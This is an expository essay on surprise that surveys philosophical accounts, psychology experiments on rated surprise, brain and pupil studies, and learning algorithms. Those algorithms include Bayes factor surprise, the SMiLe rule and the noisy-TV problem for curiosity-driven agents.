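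If this account is right, surprise depends on more than what a person knows and believes. Two people can give an event the same probability and change the same beliefs when they learn of it, yet surprise may be fitting for only one of them. Baras and Na'aman say that if a woman doesn't care about her brother, his lottery win would not be surprising to her, though she may deserve criticism for not caring. They use the same idea to defend the participants in a 1989 study by Ruma Falk. The participants found coincidences more surprising when they happened to themselves than to others. Some psychologists and statisticians considered this an error because the probabilities were the same, but a coincidence in your own life usually matters more to you.

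### Does surprise need significance?

The case for significance is strongest where nothing else differs. Suppose two lotteries have the same odds, but one pays $1 and the other $1 million. Baras and Na'aman say that winning the million merits much more surprise. Every measure of surprise based on the odds gives the two wins the same value, and so does simplicity theory, unless the larger prize makes the win easier to describe. The obvious reply is that the winner of the million feels more joy but the same surprise. Baras and Na'aman answer that surprise is a felt emotion, and that it would be odd to feel it as strongly over $1 as over $1 million. This answer will persuade only those who already think that the strength of surprise depends on the stakes.

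Deigan and Piñeros Glasscock suggest two ways of keeping significance out of the definition of surprise. One is that all emotions are fitting only when something significant is at stake, so the condition would tell us nothing about surprise in particular. Anger at a trivial slight, for example, isn't fitting either. The other is that surprise comes from a conflict with expectations, and significance only affects how strong it is. They hold that fitting surprise involves a negative verdict on one's own expectations, which makes it an emotion about knowledge. A prisoner should be surprised if all fifty sharpshooters in a firing squad miss him, unless he had some reason to think they liked him.

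This leaves them with the original puzzle, as they acknowledge. Eight heads in a row should surprise us and HHTHTTTH should not, though each has a probability of 1 in 256, so a conflict with expectations can't just be an improbable event. They rightly add that a run of eight heads somewhere in 500 tosses is no surprise, since the chance of one is a little over 60%.

*The surprise account of modal knowledge acquisition* (Boardman, 2026) does not appeal to significance. For Boardman, surprise is fitting whenever a fact is incompatible with the person's expectations, and its proper strength depends only on how badly the fact violates them. Failing to expect something is not enough. If John expects his colleague to arrive in trousers but has no view about their colour, black trousers violate none of his expectations. Faraji and colleagues hold a very similar view.

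Twenty heads violate Gita's expectation of some heads and some tails, so Boardman's account explains why they surprise her. But Boardman also says that people may expect to lose a large, fair lottery. By the same reasoning, Gita may expect any particular sequence not to come up, in which case the jumble violates an expectation too. Boardman needs a reason to exclude such expectations, and saying that Gita doesn't care about them would reintroduce significance.

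The significance account also has trouble with some cases. If a green BMW is parked at work where a red car usually parks, you may well be surprised, yet you probably don't care who parks there. Baras and Na'aman say a change of belief is important because it is relevant to something the person values, and it is hard to say what that would be here. They could answer that people value knowing what goes on around them, but that would make almost any violated expectation significant. Requiring significance would then exclude little that Boardman's account allows.

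Gita's coin raises a different difficulty. Baras and Na'aman say that we can judge whether a fact is significant, separately from whether it is surprising, by imagining that we expected it. This works for a birthday party, which still matters to you if you know about it in advance, but less well for twenty heads. If you knew that the coin had two heads, you would find the run monotonous, and its aesthetic quality would seem to have disappeared with the surprise. Gita may be responding less to the beauty of the sequence than to the fact that something so regular came from a fair coin, which is how Dessalles, and Maguire and colleagues, describe it.

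Even if significance belongs in the definition of surprise, including it doesn't provide a way to measure surprise. Baras and Na'aman ask whether it is more surprising to win €1 million in a lottery with 1,000 tickets or €1,000 in one with a million tickets. They find this hard to judge, and their account gives no way to weigh the odds against the prize. They leave open whether such surprises have any correct order, and they doubt that numbers can represent degrees of surprise. By Shannon's measure the second win is more surprising, at about 20 bits against 10, but only because the measure leaves out the size of the prizes.

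## What experiments show about surprise in people

People readily give numerical ratings of surprise when psychologists ask for them, though Baras and Na'aman doubt that numbers can represent degrees of surprise. These ratings make up much of the evidence about surprise in people, and most of the rest comes from recordings of brains and eyes.

Experimenters can test whether surprise depends only on improbability by asking people to rate how surprising they find two events that they consider equally probable. If it does, the ratings should be the same. If commitment matters, people should give a higher rating to the event that goes against something they were counting on.

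### Confident and wrong

Reisenzein (2000), in *Exploring the Strength of Association between the Components of Emotion Syndromes*, used a computerised quiz. Participants answered questions, estimated how unexpected the outcome would be, and rated their surprise when they learned the right answer. Reisenzein also recorded their facial expressions and how much they slowed down on a second task. All four measures were correlated to some extent, but the only strong correlation was between how unexpected the answer was and how surprised people felt.

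Maguire and Maguire report a correlation of −0.78 between confidence and surprise in this experiment. The more confident people had been of what turned out to be right, the less it surprised them. Squaring the correlation shows that about 61% of the variance in surprise is associated with differences in confidence.

This supports the claim that commitment matters, and people were rating real surprise at real mistakes. But it doesn't favour commitment over improbability as the explanation, because the two go together in a quiz. On a question with four possible answers, someone who is 90% sure of a wrong answer and divides the rest equally gives the right answer a probability of 3.3%, which is a Shannon surprise of 4.9 bits. Someone who is only guessing gives it 25%, or 2 bits. Shannon surprise therefore also predicts that the first person will be more surprised.

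Shannon's measure may still have the wrong mathematical shape. Maguire, Maguire and Keane (2011), in *Making Sense of Surprise*, describe Reisenzein's result as a straight-line relationship between surprise and probability. On a straight line, a fall in probability from 90% to 80% adds as much surprise as a fall from 20% to 10%. In Shannon's measure, the first fall adds 0.17 bits and the second adds 1 bit. This is only a hint, because a correlation of −0.78 leaves room for some curvature.

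### One rival or a whole field

In 2003, the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren published cases in which people's surprise at an event did not match how improbable they thought it was. In one experiment, Erik is running a 5,000-metre race with two laps to go. Some participants read that all the runners were still in one large group. Others read that Erik was second, behind a single leader, with everyone else far back. Participants rated how probable it was that Erik would win and how surprised they would be if he did. The table shows the ratings as cited by Maguire and colleagues.

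| | Erik in the group | Erik second behind one leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rated probability that Erik wins | 14.1% | 37.4% |
| Shannon surprise | 2.8 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Rated surprise, out of 5 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People rated the more probable win as more surprising, whereas Shannon's measure assigns the higher value to the less probable one. Teigen and Keren explained this with the *contrast hypothesis*, which holds that an outcome is surprising to the extent that another outcome was more probable. The leader is the obvious winner when Erik is second, but there is no obvious winner when he is in the group.

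The formula that distinguished Carla from Dan in the car park quantifies this idea. If only two runners can still win, the leader's chance is 62.6% and Erik's is 37.4%, a contrast of about 25 percentage points. If seven runners have equal chances, the contrast is zero. Good's index shows the same pattern, at 0.47 bits for the win from second place and 0 for the win from the group.

These measures predict the order of the two ratings correctly but overstate the difference between them. Both ratings are close to 4 out of 5, and they differ by only 0.2. On the contrast hypothesis, a win from the group should hardly surprise anyone, yet participants said it would surprise them a good deal. They may have been comparing Erik with "somebody else", who has an 85.9% chance of winning when Erik is in the group. That would give a contrast of 72 points and make the win from the group by far the more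 surprising one. If only some participants made this comparison, the average ratings could easily come out nearly equal.

Teigen and Keren also varied contrast in other ways, for instance by making the outcome more novel or further from what people expected, and surprise ratings rose each time. But they compared only two conditions in each experiment and did not measure how large the contrast was.

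### Rain tomorrow

Maguire and Maguire kept the probability of an event the same and changed the reason for it. They asked 84 students in Ireland to read four weather descriptions and rate how probable and how surprising rain would be the next day. Two gave a frequency ("it rains one day a week"). The other two gave a cause, such as an area of high pressure that would bring clear, sunny conditions over the next few days.

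| Description | Rated probability of rain | Shannon surprise of rain | Rated surprise, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rains five days a week | 77% | 0.4 bits | 1.5 |
| A cold front will bring unsettled weather | 79% | 0.3 bits | 1.6 |
| It rains one day a week | 15% | 2.7 bits | 2.6 |
| High pressure will bring clear, sunny weather | 16% | 2.6 bits | 5.2 |

In the last two rows, students thought rain was equally improbable but rated it twice as surprising when there was a specific forecast against it. Shannon surprise can't explain that. Contrast can't explain it either, if it means a difference between probabilities, because dry weather was about 70 percentage points more probable than rain in both cases.

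Commitment does explain it. Someone who accepts that it rains one day a week has a firm opinion about the climate but none about tomorrow's weather, much as Gita is sure her coin is fair but has no view about the next toss. Someone who accepts the forecast of clear, sunny weather has an opinion about tomorrow, and rain contradicts it.

Change of belief also explains the result. Rain tomorrow would be a reason to doubt a forecast that made it unlikely, but not to doubt that it rains one day a week. If you are 80% sure that the forecast is sound, and the probability of rain is 5% if it is sound and 60% if it is not, then the overall probability of rain is 16%, as in the experiment. If it does rain, your trust in the forecast falls from 80% to 25%, and the Bayesian surprise is about 1 bit in whichever direction the divergence between the two beliefs is calculated. For the weekly frequency, the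 Bayesian surprise is zero. The experiment therefore counts against measures that use only the probabilities of outcomes, but it does not decide between the accounts that use more.

Improbability also had a small effect of its own. Without a forecast, students rated their surprise at rain 2.6 when it fell on one day a week and 1.5 when it fell on five. Faraji and colleagues would presumably expect no difference, unless some students took "one day a week" as a reason to count on a dry day. With a specific forecast, the difference was more than three times as large, from 1.6 to 5.2.

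These averages leave out 23 of the 84 students. Maguire and Maguire dropped everyone who put the chance of rain above 20% when told "it rains one day a week". The correct answer is one in seven, or 14%, and the dropped students gave 61% on average. Comparing surprise with probability requires people who can report a probability, but excluding these students means the results describe only the three quarters of the sample who kept surprise and probability apart. The researchers suspect that the others were rating how well rain fitted their picture of the weather.

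### The alarm clock that didn't ring

Under Maguire and Maguire's *integration hypothesis*, surprise reflects how hard it is to fit an event into one's picture of the situation. This picture is usually too general to predict much. People know that it sometimes rains and that lotteries produce arbitrary numbers, and they don't try to work out why 36 came up. If an event fits the picture, they don't have to revise it, however improbable the event was.

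In one of their examples, the phone rings and you strongly expect a particular colleague, but you hear an old friend and at once remember that you had arranged for her to call. Your expectation was wrong, but you aren't surprised, because the call is easy to explain. If this is right, contradicting a belief you are committed to is not enough for surprise. A defender of the commitment account could reply that you had two conflicting beliefs, one of which you had temporarily forgotten, and that the call contradicted only one of them.

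Maguire and colleagues tested the role of explanation with 16 short stories. In one, Anna has an important job interview and sets her alarm for 7 a.m. The researchers asked 52 students how surprised they would be by one of four endings to each story.

| Ending | Example | Rated surprise, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| The expected one | The alarm woke Anna at 7 a.m. | 1.88 |
| An unexpected one | The alarm failed to ring | 4.95 |
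| The same, with an irrelevant detail | Anna had a quiet, good night's sleep and the alarm failed to ring | 5.04 |
| The same, with a cause | There was a power cut in the night and the alarm failed to ring | 4.46 |

The ending with a cause must be less probable than the plain one, because alarms can also fail without a power cut. If the alarm has a 15% chance of failing, and a third of failures come from power cuts, the plain ending has a Shannon surprise of 2.7 bits and the ending with the power cut has 4.3. Yet people rated the ending with the power cut as less surprising. They also tend to rate such endings as more probable, a mistake called the *conjunction fallacy*. In a later experiment with the same 16 stories, the average probability rating was higher for the ending with a cause in 15 of them. Surprise therefore follows the probabilities people report more closely than the ones they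 should assign.

People seem to find an unexpected event less surprising when they are told its cause, but not when they only think of a possible one. In a third experiment, 95 students read the stories in one of three conditions. Those who simply rated how surprising the unexpected endings were gave an average of 5.01. Those who first wrote down an explanation gave 4.84, which is not reliably different. Those who read the most popular of these explanations as part of the story gave 3.97.

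### Is contrast a worse predictor than probability?

Maguire and Maguire then tried to test the contrast hypothesis directly. They asked 120 students to rate either the probability or the surprise of the endings, and calculated contrast as the probability of the expected ending minus that of the unexpected one. Maguire and colleagues repeated this with 100 students, but took the probability of the expected ending from students who wrote down what they thought was most likely to happen next and rated its probability.

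| Correlation of rated surprise with | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the ending that occurred | −0.42 | −0.52 |
| Contrast | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the expected ending | | −0.34 |

Only the correlations in the first row are statistically significant. The second experiment gives weak support to the researchers' conclusion that contrast does not predict surprise. Each correlation is based on just 32 averages, two per story, so a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with any true value between about −0.05 and 0.59. All 16 stories also set up a strong expectation, so contrast could not vary much between them.

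The last row is some evidence against the view that commitment increases surprise. The more probable the expected ending, the *less* surprising people found a different one, though the result falls just short of significance. Faraji and colleagues predict the opposite. One reason for caution is that the probability of an expected ending depends on how people describe it. In one story, Sarah knocks on her parents' front door. If she expects her mother, the probability is about 50%, and if she expects either parent it is close to 100%, but a stranger at the door is just as surprising either way.

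Maguire and colleagues report that most of the students who had to write down an expectation said that one or other of the parents would open the door. They take this as support for their hypothesis, since such a general expectation is much like the general picture in it. The result supports the commitment account equally well, because Sarah was committed to finding a parent at the door but not to which one.

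### Hard to explain

Foster and Keane (2015), in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, identify felt surprise with a sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. For example, few people were surprised when Margaret Thatcher died, because she was old and in poor health. Michael Jackson's death was a shock because he was fairly young and should have been fit from dancing, but it would have been less shocking to somebody who knew about his injuries and the drugs he was taking.

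The stories used by Maguire and colleagues can be divided into two groups. In some, the ending is familiar, as when Louise goes shopping and finds she has lost her wallet. Others end more strangely, as when Bob storms into his boss's office to resign and gives his boss a hug. In a later experiment, 40 students rated how surprising the endings were, giving the familiar ones an average of 3.74 out of 7 and the strange ones 5.19.

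In a second experiment, another 40 students read eight of the stories with or without a clue to the explanation, such as that Louise's handbag was open or that Bob had been offered a promotion.

| | Without a clue | With a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar ending (lost wallet) | 3.39 | 2.23 |
| Strange ending (hugged boss) | 5.42 | 3.58 |

Students took about a second longer to rate the strange endings, 6.4 seconds against 5.4. They then wrote down as many explanations as they could, averaging 2.0 for the familiar endings and 1.8 for the strange ones. Clues also narrowed the explanations they gave. Without the clue of the open handbag, 35% suggested that Louise had dropped her wallet before putting it away, but nobody suggested this when the clue was included. Across their eight experiments, Foster and Keane found that how hard an outcome was to explain was the best predictor of surprise. People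 were also more surprised when they had to find several explanations instead of one.

The comparison of familiar and strange endings is less decisive than it looks, because belief commitment predicts the same ratings. To divide the stories, Foster and Keane asked five people whether each ending fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is close to asking whether the story had led them to rule it out. For example, few readers who see Bob march in furious are prepared for a hug. The number of explanations is a more independent measure of difficulty, but the two kinds of ending differed only slightly on it, and the difference was only just significant.

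Foster and Keane suspect that surprise may influence probability ratings, rather than the reverse, because a person asked how probable an ending is may answer by judging how surprising it seems. This is a fair concern about all the correlations between the two ratings, but it doesn't apply to Reisenzein's quiz, where people stated their confidence before they saw the answer.

Foster and Keane's theory has more trouble with the green BMW at the mall and with Lange's jumble of heads and tails. Nobody could explain why the coin produced exactly that sequence, so if surprise depended only on how hard an event is to explain, the jumble should be astonishing. Foster and Keane would answer that nobody tries to explain it, because people look for an explanation only when events stop making sense. That seems right, but then difficulty determines only how much an event surprises us, and something else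 determines whether it surprises us at all. Events stop making sense when they clash with what we took for granted, so the theory still needs something very like commitment.

### "Would" and "should"

All these experiments except the quiz asked people to imagine an event. The wording is usually "How surprised would you be if", which is almost exactly the question Shackle used to define belief. The participants were therefore predicting how surprised they would feel. They were students who had just read two or three sentences about Anna or Erik and had no stake in either.

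Some students may also answer the question by predicting a reaction, while others may judge how much surprise would be appropriate. In the rain experiment, the statement "it rains one day a week" could easily lead students to think that a rainy day should not be surprising. The low rating of 2.6 may reflect that judgement rather than how people feel when they are caught in the rain.

Every student also rated all four descriptions of the weather for both probability and surprise. Students who had just given two forecasts the same probability could see that the forecasts differed in another way, and may have looked for a way to express that difference. The gap between 2.6 and 5.2 may therefore be smaller or larger in everyday life, although none of this means that the ratings are wrong.

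### Measures that cannot disagree

Brain signals don't depend on how people read a question, but to use them, researchers have to choose a measure of how surprising each event should have been. They usually show people a long series of events, calculate a score for each one from a model of what the person believes, and check whether the signal rises and falls with the scores.

This works only if the rival measures disagree about which events are more surprising. Modirshanechi and colleagues call two measures *indistinguishable* if one always goes up when the other does. Neuroscientists often measure surprise as 1 minus the probability of an event. An event with a probability of 50% scores 0.5 on this measure and 1 bit in Shannon surprise, while an event with a probability of 1% scores 0.99 and 6.6 bits. The two measures put any set of events in the same order, so any signal that rises with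 one also rises with the other. An experimenter can still test which measure fits the signal better along a straight line, but that compares only their scales.

Some measures disagree in general but agree in a particular experiment. *Bayes factor surprise* is an example. It is meant to detect changes in the world, and it compares the probability the event would have if everything had just been reset with its probability under the observer's current belief:

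Bayes factor surprise = P(event under the starting belief) / P(event under the current belief).

Suppose one of three pictures, A, B or C, appears on a screen, and the observer has learned to expect C. In the table, the "even start" is a starting belief that gave each picture a probability of one third. The "uneven start" gave A 60%, B 1% and C 39%.

| Picture | Probability now | Shannon surprise | Bayes factor, even start | Bayes factor, uneven start |
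|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 3.3 bits | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| B | 5% | 4.3 bits | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 85% | 0.2 bits | 0.4 | 0.5 |

After an even start, B is the most surprising picture by both measures, followed by A and then C, because the numerator of the Bayes factor is the same for every picture and only the current probability affects the ranking. After an uneven start, A is the most surprising picture by the Bayes factor and B the least. B was always improbable, so its appearance is no sign of a change.

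Modirshanechi and colleagues review about 20 well-known experiments, and in all but two the starting prediction was even. An experiment with an even starting prediction can't show whether a signal follows Shannon surprise or the Bayes factor. It also can't test the amendment to confidence-corrected surprise that replaced the naive observer with the observer's own first opinion, because the two versions are then identical. Bayesian surprise and confidence-corrected surprise can still be distinguished from Shannon surprise in principle, but a small sample can hide the difference.

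The same paper cites experiments by Matthew Nassar and colleagues in which participants had to predict the next in a series of numbers scattered around an average that jumped without warning. Their predictions ignored the possibility of a jump, but after an unexpected number appeared, they revised their beliefs as if a jump had been possible all along. This supports both sides of the argument about timing. People had a definite expectation before the number came, as a defender of commitment would hold, but they thought of the explanation for the failed prediction only afterwards, as Maguire and Maguire would hold.

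### Pulses on the wrist

Sam Gijsen and colleagues (2021) compared Shannon surprise, Bayesian surprise and confidence-corrected surprise in one experiment. They gave 40 people a long series of electrical pulses on the wrist while recording *EEG*, the electrical activity picked up by electrodes on the scalp. The pulses came in runs that switched between weak and strong. For each pulse, the researchers calculated all three measures for a simulated observer who was learning the pattern.

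Modirshanechi and colleagues reported that each of the three measures had its own signature in the EEG. Signals that tracked confidence-corrected surprise began about 70 milliseconds after a pulse, and signals that tracked Bayesian surprise began at about 140 milliseconds. This order fits the working hypothesis of Faraji and colleagues that the brain first registers a clash with its current belief and then uses it to control how much to learn.

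This is the best evidence so far that something like confidence-corrected surprise exists in the brain, but it doesn't show that people feel it. Surprise takes at least 200 to 300 milliseconds to show, so a signal at 70 milliseconds comes too early to be the feeling, though it might help to cause it. The simulated observer that fitted best also forgot old pulses gradually, so its belief could never become as narrow as Fay's did after a million tosses. The measure's worst fault, giving a high score to events that were fully expected, could therefore have had little effect on the results.

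In a study by Antonio Kolossa and colleagues (2015), participants saw balls drawn from one of two kinds of urn. They knew beforehand how common each kind was, and one was more common than the other. Shannon surprise, Bayesian surprise and postdictive surprise were related to different parts of the EEG. The last two both measure how much a person has learned, so even measures of the same general kind may correspond to different processes.

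An experiment on monkeys bears more directly on the difference between unlikely and unexpected events. Kaining Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys familiar pictures that were unexpected at that moment, in either a random or a regular series, and the neurons responded differently to the two. In a regular series the monkey has a basis for expecting a particular picture, like Carla with her red car, whereas in a random series it has no more basis than Dan.

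### A stray target and a basketball game

Jill O'Reilly and colleagues (2013) separated improbability from change of belief by including two kinds of unlikely event. Participants had to move their eyes to a target as soon as it appeared. The targets clustered around one place, which moved from time to time, so a target far from the cluster could mean that the cluster had moved. Other targets in unlikely places were strays, which participants knew had no bearing on where the next target would appear. A stray therefore had high Shannon surprise but no Bayesian surprise.

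People were slower to look at improbable targets, whether or not they learned anything from them. Brain scans showed that activity in part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, varied with how improbable the target was. The anterior cingulate cortex, near the front, became more active when people revised their beliefs. Pupils widened soon after an improbable target and then shrank in proportion to how much people had learned. Visalli and colleagues later designed a reaction-time task to separate improbability from belief revision and found a distinct EEG signature for each.

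So the brain seems to track both how improbable an event was and how much it changes one's beliefs, and there may be no single signal of surprise. But such signals can be far from what people ordinarily mean by surprise. Participants knew that strays would come, and by the tenth one they probably found them no more than a nuisance.

Watching basketball comes closer to everyday surprise. James Antony and colleagues (2021) showed 20 fans the last five minutes of nine games from the American college tournament while recording their brain activity with a scanner and their pupils with a camera. Neuroscience News' *Basketball on the Brain* explains that sport is convenient for this purpose because results from earlier games can be used to estimate the probability of a win at every moment. Antony and colleagues measured surprise by how much each play changed a team's probability of winning. At surprising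 moments, such as a turnover or a late three-point shot, viewers' pupils widened rapidly and the pattern of activity in the front of the brain shifted.

The researchers also found that the effects of a surprising play depended on whether it contradicted or supported the viewers' current belief about who would win. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning. A basket by its opponents lowers this to 55%, while a basket of its own raises it to 85%. Both plays shift the probability by 15 points. The Bayesian surprise, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the later belief from the earlier one, is 0.07 bits for the first play and 0.09 bits for the second, so the play that supports the viewers' belief scores slightly higher. If brains treat the two kinds of play differently, the size of the change in belief does not fully explain their response, and it also matters whether the event contradicts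 what people already thought.

That is the most lifelike evidence that commitment plays a role, but the probabilities came from statistics rather than from the viewers, who may have had different expectations of the teams. Exciting plays also bring noise, cheering and hope, all of which can affect the brain and the eyes.

### What widens a pupil

Reisenzein and colleagues review evidence that surprising events can change heart rate, the skin's electrical conductance and pupil size, but researchers dispute whether any of these responses is specific to surprise. Pupil size is an appealing measure because people can't easily control it, but pupils also widen for other reasons, such as effort and excitement.

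Large prizes usually come with small chances of winning. *Too Good to Be True?* describes two experiments in which people priced gambles, some of which broke this familiar pattern. People took longer over the gambles that broke it, and longest over those that were surprisingly good. Their pupils also widened at surprisingly good gambles. If pupils responded only to a broken expectation, surprisingly bad gambles should have had the same effect, provided both kinds were equally rare. The result is easier to understand if people care more about an offer that might make them rich or might be a trick. Baras and Na'aman could count this result in favour of significance, though wide pupils could equally reflect interest or hard thinking.

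### Asking people which measure is right

Modirshanechi, Becker and colleagues list nine sets of experiments on people that compared several measures of surprise or novelty event by event. Eight of the nine used brain recordings, pupil responses, reaction times or people's choices. Only the oldest used people's own reports of surprise. In that study, from 2004, Macedo, Reisenzein and Cardoso compared eight formulas with the surprise that people reported about elections and sports matches.

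The best match came from a variant of the formula that separated Carla from Dan:

S = log₂(1 + P(likeliest outcome) − P(what happened)).

This measure is zero when the most likely outcome occurs, and also when all outcomes are equally likely. If three election candidates have a 55%, 40% and 5% chance of winning, it gives their victories values of 0, 0.20 and 0.58. Shannon surprise gives 0.86, 1.32 and 4.32 bits, so even a win by the favourite counts as somewhat surprising.

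This success for contrast seems to conflict with the experiments on Anna and Sarah, where contrast predicted little. The materials may explain the difference. The candidates in an election and the possible results of a match are known in advance, so everyone compares what happened with the same alternatives. Readers of a story about a knock on a door have to think of the alternatives themselves.

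## Surprise in agents that learn

Researchers who study learning mostly want to know how an observer should respond to a surprising event. *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise* (Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a friend who meets you at a coffee shop every day after work and has to cross a river on the way. Her arrival time varies with the traffic and her workload, but its average is stable. Suppose she arrives 20 minutes early one day. If the traffic was unusually light, you should average this arrival in with the others. If a new bridge has opened, the old arrival times are misleading and you should forget them.

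A measure of surprise can help a learner tell these cases apart. Researchers can judge the measure by the learner's accuracy, without asking anyone to rate how surprised they feel.

### Keeping a belief or starting afresh

Liakoni and colleagues consider a world that stays the same between abrupt changes, which occur with a fixed probability at every step. After a change, past observations are useless, so the learner has only its starting belief to go on. The Bayes factor surprise is high when an observation is much more probable under that starting belief than under the current one, and a high value is therefore a reason to start afresh.

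Fay faced this choice when she saw a tail after 1,000 heads and allowed a 1% chance that somebody had just swapped her coin for one of unknown bias. She can calculate her new belief from the ratio in four steps.

1. A tail has a probability of 1 in 1,002 if the coin is the same and 1 in 2 if it is new. Dividing 1/2 by 1/1,002 gives a Bayes factor surprise of 501.
2. Fay had given the same coin 99% and a new coin 1%. The probability of "same coin, and tails" was therefore 0.00099, and that of "new coin, and tails" was 0.005. Having seen the tail, she gives a swap a probability of 0.005/0.00599, or 83.5%.
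3. If the coin is the same, she should add the tail to her record, which gives the next toss a 99.8% chance of heads. If it is new, she should forget the 1,000 heads and learn from the tail alone, which gives heads 33.3%.
4. Mixing these two beliefs in the proportions 16.5% and 83.5% gives heads a probability of 44%.

In general, with S for the Bayes factor surprise and c for the probability of a change,

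new belief = (1 − γ) · (old belief updated as usual) + γ · (starting belief updated on this event alone),

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = c / (1 − c).

Liakoni and colleagues prove that Bayes' rule gives exactly this mixture in such a world. Modirshanechi and colleagues extend the proof to worlds where the observation also depends on a cue, such as a weather forecast or the learner's own last action.

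| What Fay sees | Bayes factor surprise | Weight on starting afresh | Probability of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 heads, then a tail | 6 | 5.7% | 82% |
| 100 heads, then a tail | 51 | 34% | 76% |
| 1,000 heads, then a tail | 501 | 83.5% | 44% |
| 1,000 heads, then another head | 0.5 | 0.5% | 99.7% |

The longer the run of heads, the more completely a tail makes Fay abandon what she learned from the run. Another head has little effect, so this measure avoids a fault of confidence-corrected surprise, which was 7.5 bits for that head. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of 501 is 9 bits, which is the tail's Shannon surprise under Fay's current belief (10 bits) minus its Shannon surprise under her starting belief (1 bit).

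The ratio is a poor guide to felt surprise when an event is improbable under both beliefs. If the coin lands on its edge, which is equally rare whatever the coin's bias, the ratio is 1 and Fay still gives a swap a 1% chance. That is correct for someone learning about the bias, but most people would be astonished to see a coin land on its edge.

The right response also depends on the kind of world the learner expects. Your friend may have arrived early because a colleague gave her a lift, which won't happen again. Liakoni and colleagues show that where odd observations are usually one-off accidents, the same ratio should control how far the learner ignores the observation, so surprise should slow learning. Their main model also doesn't allow for the world returning to an earlier state. If the new bridge closes for repairs, your friend's old arrival times become useful again, and a learner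 that had discarded them would have to relearn them from scratch.

Exact learning of this kind takes a lot of memory, because the learner has to keep a separate belief for every moment at which the world might last have changed. Liakoni and colleagues therefore tested approximations with a fixed memory. One that tracked only 20 possible histories came close to the exact answer in most of the settings they tried.

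They also propose an experiment to test whether people's bodies respond to this ratio or to Shannon surprise. Participants would predict numbers scattered around an average that occasionally jumps, knowing that new averages tend to lie near zero. Suppose someone predicts 10 and then sees either 7 or 13. Both are 3 away from the prediction, but 7 is closer to where a new average would probably lie, so it has the higher Bayes factor surprise, while 13 has the higher Shannon surprise. If pupils widen more at the 7, they are responding to the Bayes factor surprise.

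### Learning so that the same event surprises less

Faraji and colleagues built a learning rule on confidence-corrected surprise, the divergence between a learner's current belief and that of a naive observer who has seen only the latest event. They reason that a learner has adapted well if an event surprises it less the second time. On its own, this aim would make the learner adopt the naive observer's belief and discard everything it knew. They therefore limit how far the belief can move in one step, and they raise the limit for more surprising events. The best belief within the limit is

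new weight of θ ∝ p(x|θ)^γ · π(θ)^(1−γ),

where γ runs from 0, which keeps the old belief, to 1, which adopts the naive one. They call this *surprise minimization learning*, or the SMiLe rule. A setting, m, represents how readily a particular learner changes its mind.

Bayes' rule gives full weight to both the old belief and the new event, so evidence accumulates. In the SMiLe rule the two weights are exponents that add up to 1, so the learner gives up part of the old belief whenever it learns from something new. For example, Anna is 90% sure that her coin is fair. When it lands heads, she stays 90% sure under Bayes' rule but drops to 78% under the SMiLe rule if m is 0.1, the value in Faraji and colleagues' algorithm. She becomes less sure because confidence-corrected surprise assigns that head 1.04 bits, although nobody would find it surprising.

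In their first simulation, the learner sees numbers scattered around a hidden average with a standard deviation of 4. About once in 15 steps, the average jumps to a new value between −20 and 20. The learner moves its estimate part of the way towards each new number, and a larger part of the way when the number is more surprising. With m at 0.1, a number 4 away from the estimate moves it 22% of the way, and a number 20 away moves it 75%.

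The SMiLe rule beat every learner that always moved its estimate by the same fraction of the prediction error, even when that fraction was the best one for each rate of change. It did slightly worse than an approximation to Bayesian learning that uses the rate at which the average jumps. The difference was significant only when jumps were rarest, at one in 100 steps, because the SMiLe rule keeps reacting to noise when the world is nearly stable. The result supports adjusting to surprise, but it is weak evidence that commitment matters, because confidence-corrected surprise in this task is a scaled prediction error.

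Their second simulation is a better test. An agent wanders through a maze of 16 rooms, going through whichever door opens at random, and estimates 240 probabilities of getting from one room to another. The maze switches between two layouts without warning, every 200 steps on average. An ordinary Bayesian learner that assumes a single unchanging maze ended up with a blend of the two layouts. The SMiLe learner reached a given accuracy in fewer than 1,000 steps, while an algorithm programmed in advance with the number of layouts needed about ten times as long. Later in the 20,000 steps, that algorithm adapted faster and more accurately than the SMiLe learner because it could recognise a returning layout. However, it needs more computation for each extra layout, unlike the SMiLe rule.

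Liakoni and colleagues, whose team shares a member with Faraji's, later tested the SMiLe rule against exact Bayesian learning and several approximations. When it tracked a shifting average, its errors were low just after a change but high later, because its belief cannot narrow beyond a certain point. It also did worse with noisier data. In a task of estimating how often five outcomes occur, it was one of the two least accurate methods. It did better than most when the data were very noisy and changes were rarer than the methods' settings assumed.

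They also devised a variant that uses Bayes factor surprise and, when nothing seems to have changed, applies ordinary Bayesian updating to the old belief. It performed best among the methods that store only one belief. Because the variant changes both the measure of surprise and the way of learning, its success does not show that confidence-corrected surprise was at fault.

### The noisy television

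An agent that chooses where to go can also use surprise as a reward. Programmers often train agents by rewarding success, but success may be so rare at first that the agent learns nothing. They therefore add a reward for observations the agent failed to predict, which encourages it to explore unfamiliar places.

In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues described how an agent rewarded for prediction errors can get stuck. If it comes across a television showing random pictures, it can never predict the next one, so every picture brings a reward and the agent may stay there. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes two versions of the problem, one in which the television is already on and one in which the agent holds the remote control. The paper attributes the failure to confusing randomness, which no amount of data would remove, with ignorance that more data would remove. Baldi used television static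 to make the same point about Shannon surprise.

Rewarding an agent for changes in its beliefs avoids the trap in principle. The Bayesian surprise of Fay's balanced coin shrank towards zero as she kept tossing it. Likewise, an agent rewarded for Bayesian surprise would soon gain almost nothing from watching random pictures, and would earn more reward elsewhere.

This works only if the agent can represent the possibility that the pictures are random, and if its beliefs settle down. The SMiLe learner's beliefs never quite settle, so random pictures would keep changing them and bringing rewards. A large neural network also lacks an explicit list of models with a weight for each, so researchers use substitutes. *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, for example, proposes a reward based on the agent's learning progress.

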